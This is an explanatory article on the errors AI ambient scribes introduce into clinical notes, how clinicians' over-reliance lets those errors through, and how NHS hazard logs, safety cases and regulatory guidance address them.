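# Safety controls for AI clinical documentation tools: disclaimers, auto-logout and process controls against over-reliance

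## How AI documentation tools put errors into the record

AI documentation tools use generative AI to draft clinical documents such as consultation notes, referral letters and discharge summaries. Some work from the patient's existing record. The most studied kind, the ambient scribe, works from a recording of the conversation between clinician and patient; the National Health Service in England calls it ambient voice technology. In both cases, a clinician must read, correct and approve the draft. The approved text, called the signed note, then becomes part of the patient's record.

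AI documentation tools appeal to clinicians because they promise to save time. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (Anderson, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which family doctors spent nearly six hours a day in the electronic record, and reports that nearly a third of medical groups had adopted an ambient scribe by early 2024. The savings look modest so far. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) describes the largest comparison, of 8,581 clinicians at five academic medical centres, in which adoption was associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation for every eight hours of scheduled patients.

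The tools save those minutes by having clinicians check a draft instead of writing the note, so the safety of the record now depends heavily on that check. As safeguards, hospitals and regulators have introduced rules about who signs, disclaimers warning that AI wrote the text, auto-logout (which ends a user's session after a period of inactivity), audits and second checks. Whether any of these changes how a clinician reads a draft depends a good deal on what drafts get wrong and how visible the mistakes are.

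### One consultation, from microphone to record

In an invented but ordinary case, a woman of 58 tells her GP that her chest has felt tight on the stairs for two weeks. Her brother had a heart attack at 50, and she once came out in a rash after taking aspirin. The GP listens to her heart and finds nothing wrong. The GP suggests a beta blocker but drops the idea after remembering her asthma, then books an ECG, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity.

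The microphone of a phone or laptop makes a digital recording of the sound in the room. Every later stage works from that recording, so anything nobody said aloud is missing. Here that includes the heart sounds, because the GP listened in silence. In *Ambient scribe in general practice*, a before-and-after study, GPs often had to add examination findings by hand because they had not spoken them in enough detail. Background noise, masks and people talking over one another also make the recording worse.

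Speech recognition software then produces a transcript by choosing the words that best fit both the sound and the statistical patterns in its training data. When the sound is unclear, several wordings may fit, and the software can get drug names wrong. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports that cardiologists working in Dutch found the stomach drug pantoprazole transcribed as *plantenzorg*, "plant care". Missing a sound as small as "mm-hm" can also matter, since it may be a patient's whole answer to a question about allergies. Anderson's team played recordings of 14 simulated visits to five scribe platforms. The four that produced transcripts averaged 13.9 errors per transcript, but only about a fifth of those errors reached the note. The team suspects that later stages repair some of the rest from context.

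The next step is speaker labelling, which engineers call diarisation. The software groups stretches of speech by voice and assigns each voice a role, such as clinician, patient or relative. An error here attributes the words to the wrong person without changing them, so a GP's question about arm pain can become the patient's complaint of it.

The labelled transcript, with instructions about headings and style, goes into a large language model, the type of program behind AI chatbots. The model writes the note by repeatedly predicting which text should come next. It also has to select what to include, because a consultation contains far more than a note should. *For the record*, a review of the technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, distinguishes transcription, which requires fidelity to what people said, from deciding what the record can safely leave out, which requires judgement. For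 the woman with the tight chest, the model should keep the rash and the brother, leave out the small talk, and account for the beta blocker being raised and dropped within a sentence.

The draft appears on the GP's screen under the usual headings, in competent clinical prose. The GP edits and signs it. Kuhn notes that clinicians remain responsible for what they sign, regardless of who or what drafted it.

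A cardiologist then reads the note before seeing the patient, a pharmacist checks it for allergies, a coder translates it into billing codes, and another AI tool may summarise it. Smith and Judeh (2026), in *A prebill control plane for record integrity*, describe how a record loses detail as it is passed on. In their composite case, a woman of 34 has a blood clot in the lung after a long flight, while taking the contraceptive pill. The emergency note is reduced to the diagnosis and treatment. It leaves out the flight, the pill and her need for oxygen, which are recorded only in scattered parts of the chart. She received the right care, but the next clinician may see only the short version. Copying and pasting spread errors through records long before generative AI did, but Smith and Judeh argue that AI can make the spread faster and harder to trace.

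### Four kinds of error

A hallucination is content in a draft that the conversation or source record does not support. In Avant's *AI scribes in practice* (2025), a collection of members' experiences from an Australian medical insurer, one doctor described a draft recording an entire neurological examination that never took place. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), for which the researchers ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, reports a more dangerous case. A patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer to the allergy question, and one scribe's note recorded a definite aspirin allergy, which might lead a later reader to withhold aspirin during a suspected heart attack. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) divides hallucinations into fabrications, negations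 (the draft reverses a fact), invented causes, and passages that mix unrelated topics.

This definition depends on whether the draft matches the source, not on whether it is true. "Heart sounds normal" in the draft for the woman with the tight chest would be a hallucination, even though the GP did find them normal. False statements can also arise before the software does anything. Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, scripted 20 interpreter mistakes into consultations held in Spanish and English. Two scribes repeated 11 and 12 of them in their notes. In one scene the interpreter left black stools out of the doctor's question, the patient answered "no" to the rest, and both notes recorded that the patient had denied black stools. Comparing the draft with the doctor's words would not expose that error, because the doctor did ask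 about black stools.

An omission is clinically relevant content in the source that is missing from the draft. In one of Anderson's simulated visits, a pregnant woman who was worried about her baby's movements reported an aspirin allergy, and two of the five platforms left out the allergy.

Misattribution occurs when the tool records something that was said but attaches it to the wrong person. One of Avant's doctors explained to a patient why the surgery would be short of a doctor the following week, and the scribe recorded that the patient was going on holiday. That error was harmless, but in the Fox audit a scribe recorded a cancer in a patient's maternal grandmother as the mother's, which could change an estimate of inherited risk.

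Lost context is the hardest of the four to define. The note keeps the words but drops what gave them their meaning, such as a doubt, a date or a change of mind. A clinician told TechTarget about a patient who said she could try to eat more meat for protein, from which the tool inferred that she was vegetarian. Fox and colleagues describe a clinician who proposed a thumb splint and immediately withdrew the suggestion, but two of the three products recorded the splint as applied. The beta blocker in the invented consultation could be misrecorded in the same way. Notes can also make a statement more or less definite than it was. One of the Fox notes recorded an ECG as done that day when it still had to be arranged. In Anderson's case of pneumonia with sepsis, a clinician decided to admit the patient at once and start antibiotics, but the note recorded a plan to consider admission and to treat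 if tests confirmed an infection. It was the only error in that study that the clinicians grading harm thought could be fatal.

Clinicians sometimes welcome rewording that a strict auditor would penalise. In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* (Bokhari, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026), psychiatrists in a focus group liked it when the AI scribe recorded a plain question about hearing voices as "denied auditory hallucinations". The researchers were less sure, because the phrase suggests a formal assessment that may not have happened.

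Of the four, omissions are the hardest to catch by reading. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, explain this as the difference between recognition and recall. A clinician can recognize an invented sentence on the page but has to recall a missing one from the visit, and that memory fades if the clinician reviews drafts after several more patients. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) adds that omissions also take more work to fix, because a clinician can delete a wrong line but must reconstruct missing details, which is the work the tool was meant to remove.

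To find hallucinations, reviewers in the Asgari study had to check about 13,000 note sentences against the transcripts. To find omissions, they had to go through nearly 50,000 transcript sentences and decide whether each belonged in the note. A GP at the end of a morning surgery does not check notes this way. Automated checkers do not solve the problem yet either. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion paper to the Fox audit, reports that language models set to review notes are good at verifying what a note contains but near chance at spotting what it lacks. A template can expose some gaps, but only in the topics it covers. Bokhari's psychiatrists saw "not assessed" printed against forensic history, a topic they had skipped.

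### How often drafts go wrong

The most quoted error rates come from a study by Asgari and colleagues, in which reviewers marked 1.47% of note sentences (191 of 12,999) as hallucinations and 3.45% of transcript sentences (1,712 of 49,590) as wrongly left out. The study used GPT-4, a 2023 model, to write notes from transcripts of mock primary care consultations. It ran 18 experiments of 25 notes each, mostly varying the instructions or the workflow. Fifty doctors reviewed the 450 notes, two to a note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

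Those percentages have different denominators, though *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* presents both as findings from the 13,000 note sentences. Each note averaged about 0.4 hallucinated sentences and 3.8 omitted ones. The reviewers marked an error as major if it could change diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected. That applied to 44% of hallucinations and 17% of omissions, and Asgari's team concludes that hallucinations are more likely to cause harm. This is right for any single error, but the reviewers found 286 major omissions and 84 major hallucinations, so a clinician who only looked for hallucinations would have missed most of the major errors.

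There are three reasons to treat the 1.5% rate as a loose guide. The model worked from written transcripts, so the rate excludes errors from microphones and speech recognition. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, a company that sells such a tool. The rate also pools good configurations with bad ones. One experiment, in which the model listed the facts before writing the note, accounted for 25 of the 84 major hallucinations, and the team abandoned it. The configuration that did best on hallucinations produced one major hallucination in 25 notes.

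Other teams tested commercial products and counted in other units.

| Study | Material | Headline rate | Omissions as share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | 450 notes, mostly by GPT-4, from written transcripts | 1.47% of note sentences hallucinated; 3.45% of transcript sentences wrongly omitted | 90%, from the study's counts |
| Biro and colleagues | 44 drafts by two products, from scripts that residents and researchers read aloud | 70% of drafts with at least one error | 83% and 54% for the two products |
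| Anderson and colleagues | Five platforms, 14 simulated visits | 26.3% of key clinical elements missing or wrong | 76.3% |
| Fox and colleagues | 565 notes by three products, mid-2026 | 31.3% of notes with at least one verified failure | 23.1% |

Much of the spread comes from the reviewers' standards. Fox and colleagues had AI models propose errors, then told a panel of other AI reviewers to refute every one they reasonably could. Two clinicians checked small samples of the errors that remained and upheld 20 of 21 and 12 of 12. When the team replaced the strict instruction with the kind of standard a reviewer might apply informally before sign-off, the share of notes with a failure rose from 27.8% to 96.5% in a sample of 115. The strict standard also explains some of the low omission figure, because a wrong dose is hard to refute, but a reviewer can nearly always argue that a missing detail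 was unnecessary. Neither percentage is the true rate, and a hospital that is quoted such a figure by a vendor should ask who counted the errors and under what instructions.

The largest comparison with human note-takers appeared in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in April 2026. Ashok Reddy and colleagues, working for the US Veterans Health Administration, recorded five standardised primary care visits with actors as patients. According to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), eleven scribe products and 18 clinicians wrote notes from the recordings, and 30 raters who did not know which notes were AI-generated scored them out of 50 on ten qualities such as accuracy and thoroughness. The human notes scored higher in all five visits. EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes, New Study Finds* reports the widest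 gap, 43.8 for humans to 20.3 for AI, in a visit about back pain with background noise. The scores were 42.2 to 34.8 for a chest pain visit with masks and 38.4 to 32.8 for a heart failure visit with a nurse. The differences in the other two visits, both with accented speech, were not statistically significant.

The noisy-room result fits the idea that much of the trouble starts with audio capture. However, the scores do not measure errors or harm, and the rating scale's reliability is in doubt. Fox and colleagues cite a study of 220 emergency department notes in which two ratings made with the scale's parent version barely correlated (0.07). Reddy's team used six raters for each note, which should reduce some of that inconsistency. The clinicians also wrote from recordings, without the interruptions of a real clinic. Anderson, commenting on the study in The Hospitalist, raised what may be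 its biggest limitation. It scored raw drafts, but clinicians usually edit a draft before it goes into the chart.

### Notes that people write

Human notes are a flawed benchmark. Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier study that found an average of one error and four omissions per human-written note. In one of their own experiments, notes that clinicians wrote from the transcripts had slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions. Fox and colleagues describe a vendor's study that found hallucinations in 31% of ambient notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits.

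Tools that summarise existing records rather than conversations show a similar pattern. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compared the two kinds of summary for 100 hospital stays at the University of California, San Francisco. According to Smith and Judeh, the AI versions contained more errors and scored higher for potential harm, although their surface quality was acceptable.

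An AI draft that contains an error may be no worse than what the clinician would have typed. But a doctor may sign a drafted "no allergies" after only a glance, whereas writing it would have required at least some thought.

### Why a fluent draft gets less checking

Clinicians miss many of the errors in AI drafts. This can have several causes, though people tend to attribute it to automation bias.

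Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. Over-reliance is accepting an output that proper checking would have led the user to correct. It can occur only when a draft is faulty, so automation bias can affect a clinician all day without consequence. If a GP trusts the tool and signs ten drafts unread, of which nine are sound and one omits an allergy, the GP has shown automation bias ten times and over-relied once.

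Anchoring is the tendency of a first figure or idea to influence later judgement. A referral letter can anchor a GP as easily as a computer can. An anchored GP still reads the draft and thinks about it. But if the draft opens with "likely muscular chest pain", a GP who would have listed a cardiac cause first when writing from scratch moves only slightly away from the muscular explanation. Checking the facts may not help, because every fact can be correct.

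A GP can miss errors through lack of time, without any bias. They know the draft needs reading but have four people in the waiting room. Imagining each GP with ten free minutes helps to separate the causes. The hurried GP would read the draft and find the missing allergy, the one who trusts the tool would sign without reading, and the anchored one would reread everything and keep the diagnosis. In real clinics the causes mix, and the tool can contribute to more than one of them. Anderson and colleagues suggest that licence fees may lead organisations to press clinicians to see more patients, which would cut the time for review just as familiarity builds trust. Safeguards have to match the cause, because an on-screen warning doesn't give a hurried GP more time, and extra time does little for a GP who sees no reason to use it.

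Kuhn argues that readers may not check an AI-generated note as carefully as they should when it reads as if a clinician wrote it. A note that a person wrote in a rush usually looks rushed. A language model's prose is equally smooth whether a sentence came from the conversation or from a statistical pattern, so the reader loses a cue for where to slow down. Fox and colleagues found notes in which "yesterday" had become a specific calendar date. They expect busy readers to miss such details, but did not test this.

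A tool that is usually right also discourages checking. On Asgari's counts, about one sentence in 68 is hallucinated. A major hallucination appears about once in 155 sentences, which is more than five notes of average length. With the best instructions, there was one major hallucination in 25 notes. A GP who checks every line of those 25 notes for inventions finds one that matters, while the other 24 notes suggest that checking is wasted effort. If the tool improves, checking finds even less, and readers become less attentive to the errors that remain. A more accurate tool can still make the record safer overall, but if attention falls, the signed notes will improve by less than the drafts did. After a first day with a scribe, one of Bokhari's psychiatrists said it was a good thing that the tool was not 100% accurate.

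## Hazard logs and safety cases: how a safeguard is chosen and judged

Hospitals that adopt an AI documentation tool have to judge how far they can rely on clinicians to check its output, and what safeguards to add where that checking falls short. In England, two clinical safety standards set out a formal method for this. DCB0129 applies to the company that makes a health IT system, and DCB0160 to the organisation that puts it into use, such as a hospital trust or a GP practice. Under both, a team keeps a hazard log of the ways the system could harm patients, chooses controls, and writes a safety case arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable.

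The standards date from 2009 and the current versions from 2018, before ambient scribes spread through the health service. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, the standards do not adequately address AI, ambient voice technology or software that suppliers update in short, continuous cycles. In 2025 NHS England held 11 focus groups on a revision, followed by a public consultation that closed on 11 September 2026. NHS England's questionnaire asked whether low-risk products should face fewer requirements and whether the guidance should extend to AI. Until a revision is published, teams assessing scribes work from the 2018 versions.

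For now, health bodies are legally required only to have regard to the two standards. Parliament has changed their duty on information standards from "have regard to" to "must comply", and since February 2026 the law has allowed a similar duty on IT suppliers, but NHS England expects to use these powers in future revisions of the standards. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* calls compliance mandatory, which seems inconsistent with the current duty.

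### From hazard to remaining risk

RDaSH, an NHS trust in northern England, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm to a patient. Clinical risk combines how severe the harm would be with how likely it is. The trust's clinical safety officer runs a workshop where people from clinical services and IT list the hazards of a new system. For each hazard, the log must include the causes, the effect on the patient, the controls and a score.

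People often get the first step, identifying the hazard, wrong. *A Structured Methodology for Systematically Describing Health Informatics Hazards* (White, 2019) starts from the view that the concept of a hazard is not well understood. The hazard is the situation that endangers the patient, such as a record with a false allergy in it. With an AI scribe, that error could be caused by a hallucination, a garbled recording or a tired clinician. It is tempting to log "hallucination" as the hazard, and a team that does so will tend to look only for controls on the model.

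The team then picks a word for severity and a word for likelihood, and reads the score off a grid. This is the version in the NHS's *Core Information Standard*:

| Severity of harm | Very low likelihood | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Significant | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Considerable | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Major | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Catastrophic | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

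Major harm includes the death of one patient, and catastrophic harm includes the deaths of several. The likelihood categories are not defined by numbers. Medium means "possible", low means that harm could occur but usually won't, and very low means negligible or nearly so. A score of 4 or 5 is unacceptable, and the team must reduce it. A score of 3 is undesirable, and acceptable only when further reduction is impractical. A score of 2 is acceptable if further reduction would cost more than it is worth, and a score of 1 needs no action.

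Each hazard gets two scores. The initial risk accounts for existing controls, and the remaining risk also accounts for controls the team adds. The boundary between the two sets of controls is unclear. Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6* (2025), by a consultancy that trains safety officers, reports that organisations fill in the hazard log columns for them very differently. The official guidance describes existing controls as measures that are in place now and will stay in place. Safehand points out that an added control is also "in place" once the system is live, so by that wording it would lower the initial risk, when common sense suggests it should lower the remaining one. By its own convention, Safehand treats ordinary professional practice and training as existing controls, and everything the project brings in as added.

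Clinician review of AI drafts falls on that boundary. One team could call it an existing control because doctors have always read letters before signing them, while another could call it an added control because checking a machine's draft is a new task that the tool creates. A team that lists review in both columns counts the same reading twice, which makes the tool look safer than it is.

The clinical safety officer reviews the safety case and gives clinical sign-off, but senior management decides whether to accept the remaining risk. At RDaSH, the chief executive or the director of health informatics authorises deployment and accepts that risk on the trust's behalf. RDaSH also keeps evidence in the log that each control is in place, and reviews every risk at least once a year.

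The safety case is an argument that the system is safe for a given use, in a given setting, at a given point in its life. A supplier can reuse one DCB0129 case for every customer, but each customer needs its own DCB0160 case. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires a supplier's log to show the history of each hazard, from detection to monitoring, in enough detail for the customer to do its own assessment. The NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* explains that a supplier must tell the customer about any control it has transferred, and the customer must then assess it and put it into effect. With a scribe, the obvious control to transfer is clinician review. If the supplier's log lists "user checks every note" as a control, the hospital must make sure that clinicians do so.

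### Which safeguards come first

Safety engineers use a hierarchy of controls, which ranks controls by how much they depend on people. ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, puts safe design first, then protective measures, then warnings and training. Other fields use similar rankings. At SLAC, an American physics laboratory, *Hazard Control Selection and Management Requirements* (2024) requires staff to eliminate or replace an unacceptable hazard as far as feasible before adding other controls. The VHA National Center for Patient Safety, part of the US veterans' health service, advises teams to place a control at the earliest feasible point in the process and allows several controls for one hazard.

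AI documentation tools fit into this order roughly as follows.

| Safeguard | Place in the hierarchy | What its effect depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping allergies out of the AI's task, so that the clinician enters them | Design | The clinician remembering to do so |
| A better microphone, model or set of instructions | Design | Fresh tests after each change |
| Automatic cross-check of the draft against the patient's allergy list | Protective measure | The allergy being on the list, and someone acting on the alert |
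| A lock that keeps unsigned drafts out of the record | Protective measure | The person who signs having read the draft |
| Auto-logout | Protective measure | Somebody having left a session open |
| Sign-off rules, second checks, audits and training | Procedure | Time, habit and staffing |
| Disclaimer | Warning | The reader noticing it and having time to act |

Measures of review behaviour, such as edit rates, are not in the table because they do not themselves prevent errors. They are useful for checking whether the procedures and warnings work.

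The team has to match each control to a cause before ranking the candidates, because a control can rank high in the hierarchy without being relevant to the hazard. Auto-logout ranks above training because it needs no effort from the clinician, but it acts on unattended screens and has no effect on what the draft leaves out. Matching controls to causes also means treating sign-off as two controls. The lock is a protective measure because software can reliably stop an unsigned draft from entering the record. Reading the draft is a procedure, since software can't make anyone do it.

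Design controls also have drawbacks. If the GP enters allergies by hand, the tool can't omit them, but the GP saves less time and can still forget. *Clinical Referral Information Standard* (2019), a safety report on referral letters by the Professional Record Standards Body (PRSB), dealt with that hazard before generative AI arrived. Its controls include an allergy field in which the clinician must choose an answer, such as "no known allergies" or "no information available". The field works as a prompt for a person, but it can lead a language model to supply an answer that nobody gave.

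### A missing drug allergy, worked through

The 58-year-old woman in the invented consultation told her GP that aspirin had once given her a rash. A hazard-log entry covering her case might look like this, with scores that are also invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A signed note lacks a drug allergy that the patient reported |
| Causes | Unclear audio; a garbled drug name in the transcript; a speaker label that gives the patient's words to someone else; omission by the model; a clinician who does not notice before signing |
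| Effect | A later prescriber relies on the note and gives the drug; reactions range from a rash to death |
| Existing controls | Clinicians read notes before signing; prescribers ask about allergies; pharmacists check prescriptions |
| Initial risk | Major harm, medium likelihood: 3 |
| Added controls | A disclaimer on every draft; an automatic cross-check against the patient's allergy list |
| Remaining risk | Major harm, low likelihood: 3 |
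| Acceptance | Director of health informatics, after sign-off by the clinical safety officer |
| Next review | After any change of model, and at least once a year |

Severity is major because the entry covers every drug allergy, including those that can kill. None of the controls makes an allergic reaction milder, so only a lower likelihood can reduce the remaining score. For major harm, medium and low likelihood both score 3, so the score has not changed even though the hospital has added two controls, one of them fairly strong. It would fall to 2 only if the team rated the likelihood "very low", so an assessor who wants a better score has a reason to choose that rating.

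Likelihood here means the likelihood of harm, which is much lower than the likelihood of the error. Most missing allergies will harm nobody, because the patient never needs the drug or someone asks again before prescribing it. This is a good reason for an assessor to choose "low", but the score then depends on later safeguards, which the hospital may not have tested either.

Severity should arguably also be scored higher, because a software update that makes the model drop allergies endangers every patient seen until somebody notices, while a clinician who forgets to write down an allergy endangers one. Several deaths count as catastrophic on the grid, and catastrophic harm at low likelihood scores 4, which is unacceptable. Whether the tool goes live can therefore depend on whether the team considers one faulty note or a faulty release.

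If the team settles on a rating of 3, it may accept the risk only when further reduction is impractical. This rule is probably the most useful part of the method for choosing safeguards. A hospital that had added only a disclaimer would have to explain why an automatic cross-check was impractical. It might have a good reason, such as the scribe having no access to the allergy list, or the reason might just be cost. TEWV's *Clinical Risk Management Procedure* (2023), from another northern trust, puts a risk-benefit analysis after controls are chosen and before they are introduced. That analysis could weigh the time clinicians save against the allergies that are still omitted.

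In PRSB's report, the team gave "critical data absent" a remaining score of 2, counting on headings, fixed answers and training to reduce the risk. It gave a remaining score of 5 to a different allergy problem, in which a clinician codes the allergy as a diagnosis and the prescribing software can't use it, and left this for software developers and hospitals to solve. The report doesn't estimate how often a heading or a training session prevents an omission. Its hazard workshop was a 90-minute online meeting of three GPs, although a survey and wider consultation also contributed to the log. The team expected developers to reduce each risk to 2, "or better than human transcription alone". Comparing the tools with human transcription is sensible, but it requires an error rate for human notes.

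### The sum behind the score

A team can replace the vague likelihood words, at least in part, with a short calculation:

errors reaching the record = drafts × share with the error × (1 − catch rate)

The catch rate is the share of errors in drafts that clinicians correct before signing. In an example with invented figures, a hospital produces 10,000 drafts, and 100 of them omit an allergy the patient reported. If clinicians catch 60% of these errors, 40 reach the record. If a disclaimer raises the catch rate to 65%, 35 reach it. If an automatic cross-check then finds half of those 35, about 18 remain.

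| Controls | Calculation | Missing allergies in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician review only | 10,000 × 1% × (1 − 0.60) | 40 |
| Review and disclaimer | 10,000 × 1% × (1 − 0.65) | 35 |
| Review, disclaimer and cross-check | 35 × 0.5 | about 18 |

In this example the cross-check removes far more errors than the disclaimer, which only lowers the number left from 20 to 18. That ranking depends on the invented numbers, and a disclaimer that changed how people read would do better. The most worrying input is the assumption that clinicians catch 60% of the missing allergies. If they catch only 30%, the hospital starts with 70 missing allergies, and a cross-check that halves them still leaves 35, close to the 40 it expected without a cross-check.

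The final step also assumes that the cross-check works equally well on the errors clinicians miss and the errors they catch, which is probably wrong. The check can only find allergies already on the patient's list, and those are also the ones a GP is most likely to know about. Suppose that half of the 100 missing allergies are on the list and half are new, and that clinicians catch 45 of the listed ones but only 20 of the new ones. They still catch 65% overall, but only five of the 35 they miss are on the list, so the cross-check finds five and 30 remain. If the woman with the tight chest is mentioning the aspirin rash for the first time, the check would find nothing. Comparing the draft with the transcript as well would help, if the transcript is accurate.

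Clinicians may also read less carefully once they know software is checking for them. By the formula, if the cross-check finds half of what clinicians miss, their catch rate would have to fall from 65% to 30% before the record was back to 35 missing allergies. A smaller fall would reduce the benefit without cancelling it. However, less careful reading would also let through errors that have no cross-check, such as a wrong date or a dropped plan. Those errors belong to other entries in the log.

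Suppose, for illustration, that one missing allergy in 100 leads to a serious reaction. Then 40 errors mean 0.4 serious reactions per 10,000 drafts, and 18 errors mean 0.18. An assessor could fairly label either rate "possible" or "could occur but usually won't", so the grid doesn't distinguish the two hospitals, even though patients at one face less than half the risk. A log that listed the estimated number of errors beside the score would show the difference.

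Measuring the catch rate well enough to choose between controls takes a very large sample, which may be why a hospital would settle for an assumption. Telling a 60% catch rate from a 65% one, at the usual statistical thresholds, takes roughly 1,500 missing allergies with the disclaimer and 1,500 without it. At one missing allergy per 100 drafts, that is about 300,000 drafts. Researchers can use far fewer drafts by planting known errors in them, though clinicians in a simulation may read more carefully than they do at the end of a surgery. Large differences also take fewer drafts to detect, and a hospital that audited a few hundred signed notes against recordings would at least learn whether its assumed 60% was far off.

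### How many NHS systems have a safety case

Many parts of the NHS have not done even the unmeasured version. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in England in early 2025. The 178 that reported how many digital systems they used had 14,747 in total, counting a product once for each organisation that used it. The researchers counted a system as fully assured if the organisation held safety case reports under both standards.

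Of the 9,292 systems with usable data, 17.3% were fully assured and about 70% had no documented assurance under either standard. The fully assured share was higher when calculated for each organisation, with a median of 25.6% and a mean of 34.7%, so the organisations with the most systems tended to do worse. The study reached its headline figure of more than 10,000 unassured systems by also applying the 70% to organisations that gave only a total.

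The study has limits as a guide to AI scribes. The organisations reported on themselves and disagreed about which systems counted, reporting anywhere from none to 1,115. The sample also included old software, bought before anyone asked for a safety case. A council of clinical safety officers argued in 2024 that such systems probably carry less risk after years of trouble-free use. Oskrochi and colleagues disagree, and point to a coding fault in a heart-risk calculator that went unnoticed or uncorrected for seven years. Ambient scribes are new, so neither reason for lacking a safety case applies to them, and hospitals may do better with them than with older systems. The study did not cover general practice. A missing safety case doesn't prove that a system is dangerous, and the researchers did not judge the quality of the cases that existed, though they mention some made of barely adapted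 templates and others that staff had not updated when the software changed.

In a second analysis, published in August 2026, the same researchers attributed the low compliance to poor understanding of the standards, immature governance, weak assurance processes, and the habit of adding the safety officer's role to someone's existing job, according to BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation*. Organisations had about one full-time equivalent safety officer each, and hospital and other provider trusts about 1.3. Since such trusts reported 107 systems on average, each full-time officer would have around 80 to look after, with less than three working days a year for each system. Free-text replies suggested that even this overstated the time available. The training that qualifies a clinician for the role typically takes 9 to 12 hours, according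 to Oskrochi and colleagues.

Staffing explains much of the missing evidence, but probably not all of it. About three-quarters of systems lacked evidence of the supplier's safety case, which the hospital only has to request and file. One organisation replied that it did not request the document during procurement because suppliers should provide it by default. In *The NHS's digital blind spot*, Grimes and Oskrochi, two members of the same team, accept that better resourcing alone won't solve the problem, and want health leaders to demand the evidence before they sign a contract. Both sell clinical safety services, so they would gain from stricter enforcement, though that does not alter what the organisations reported. 8fold Governance, another consultancy in the field, also says in *Cutting Through the Noise on DCB0129/0160 Compliance* that the NHS applies the standards unevenly.

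No central body checks compliance, and NHS England's focus groups called the present arrangements insufficient. The researchers want the Care Quality Commission, which inspects health providers in England, to check it. Inspectors could easily count safety cases, but they would find it harder to tell whether the catch rate behind a score came from an audit of signed notes or from a guess. A safety officer with three days for each system will often have had to guess.

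## What regulators and health systems require

As of late 2026, an AI documentation tool that only drafts text for a clinician can go into use in the NHS in England without any national body testing its accuracy. The clinician who signs the draft must check it, and the hospital or GP practice must make sure they do. Most of the current rules date from 29 July 2026, when NHS England updated its guidance on ambient scribes, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published guidance on which scribes are medical devices, and the two bodies sent NHS leaders a joint letter.

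### What NHS England asks of hospitals and practices

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, now in its third version, is for the people who run technology in NHS organisations. Under the guidance, organisations should appoint a clinical safety officer, complete DCB0160 documents, connect the scribe to the patient record, train staff and monitor results. The list of actions has one line on clinician review, under which organisations should ensure that users review and approve any output before anything further is done with it.

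NHS England also names over-reliance and automation bias among the risks that organisations need to mitigate. It offers little guidance on how to do so beyond training, which should reinforce that practitioners remain responsible for reviewing and revising the output. That may help a new user, but a GP who signs drafts unread because the last 20 were fine already knows they are responsible.

The questions that NHS England suggests putting to suppliers are more useful. They cover whether the user can see and correct the transcript, whether it is still available once the note exists, how long the output stays on screen, and whether the user controls what goes into other systems. The answers determine whether a careful clinician could check a draft at all, since a GP who can't open the transcript can only compare the note with memory. But NHS England presents the questions as points to clarify,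 and a trust could get a poor answer and still buy the product.

Once the scribe is in use, the organisation should audit clinical documents, review incident reports and collect its own data independently of the manufacturer. An audit of signed notes would show how many errors remained. To estimate the share of errors clinicians caught, the auditor would also need the recording and the original draft, so the most important question to ask a supplier may be how long it keeps each.

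NHS England has been slow to provide example hazard logs. Its web page *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, last edited in May 2026, lists example hazard logs and safety cases among the material due in 2026 or 2027. Version 3 of the guidance, published in July, describes the templates as still in development in one passage and promises them for early 2026 in another. Without them, each organisation writes its own hazard log entry for the risk that a clinician misses an error.

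### What the supplier registry checks

NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* lists 30 suppliers, which certify themselves. Each submits the certificates and registrations specified in the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, the NHS's standard checklist for digital products, and evidence of benefit in the kind of NHS setting where it wants to sell. NHS England accepts case studies or reports as evidence, so a case study about time saved would seem to qualify. Suppliers must also add safeguards against misuse and explain how they monitor performance.

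NHS England staff then do what they call "preliminary completion checks", which seems to mean confirming that the documents are there. They don't endorse any supplier, and they leave all assurance and decisions to the local organisation. A registry listing therefore shows that a scribe's maker sent in the paperwork, but not how many errors the scribe makes or whether clinicians catch them. The listing still has some value, because Oskrochi and colleagues found many NHS systems without a supplier's safety case.

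### What the joint letter expects of boards

The MHRA's chief executive, Lawrence Tallon, also signed NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), the joint letter to the chief executives and technology leads of NHS trusts and of integrated care boards, which plan local services. Under the letter, boards should assure themselves that users remain responsible for reviewing, validating and approving AI output before anyone relies on it for patient care. Staff should know that the output may be inaccurate, and accountability for reviewing it should be clear.

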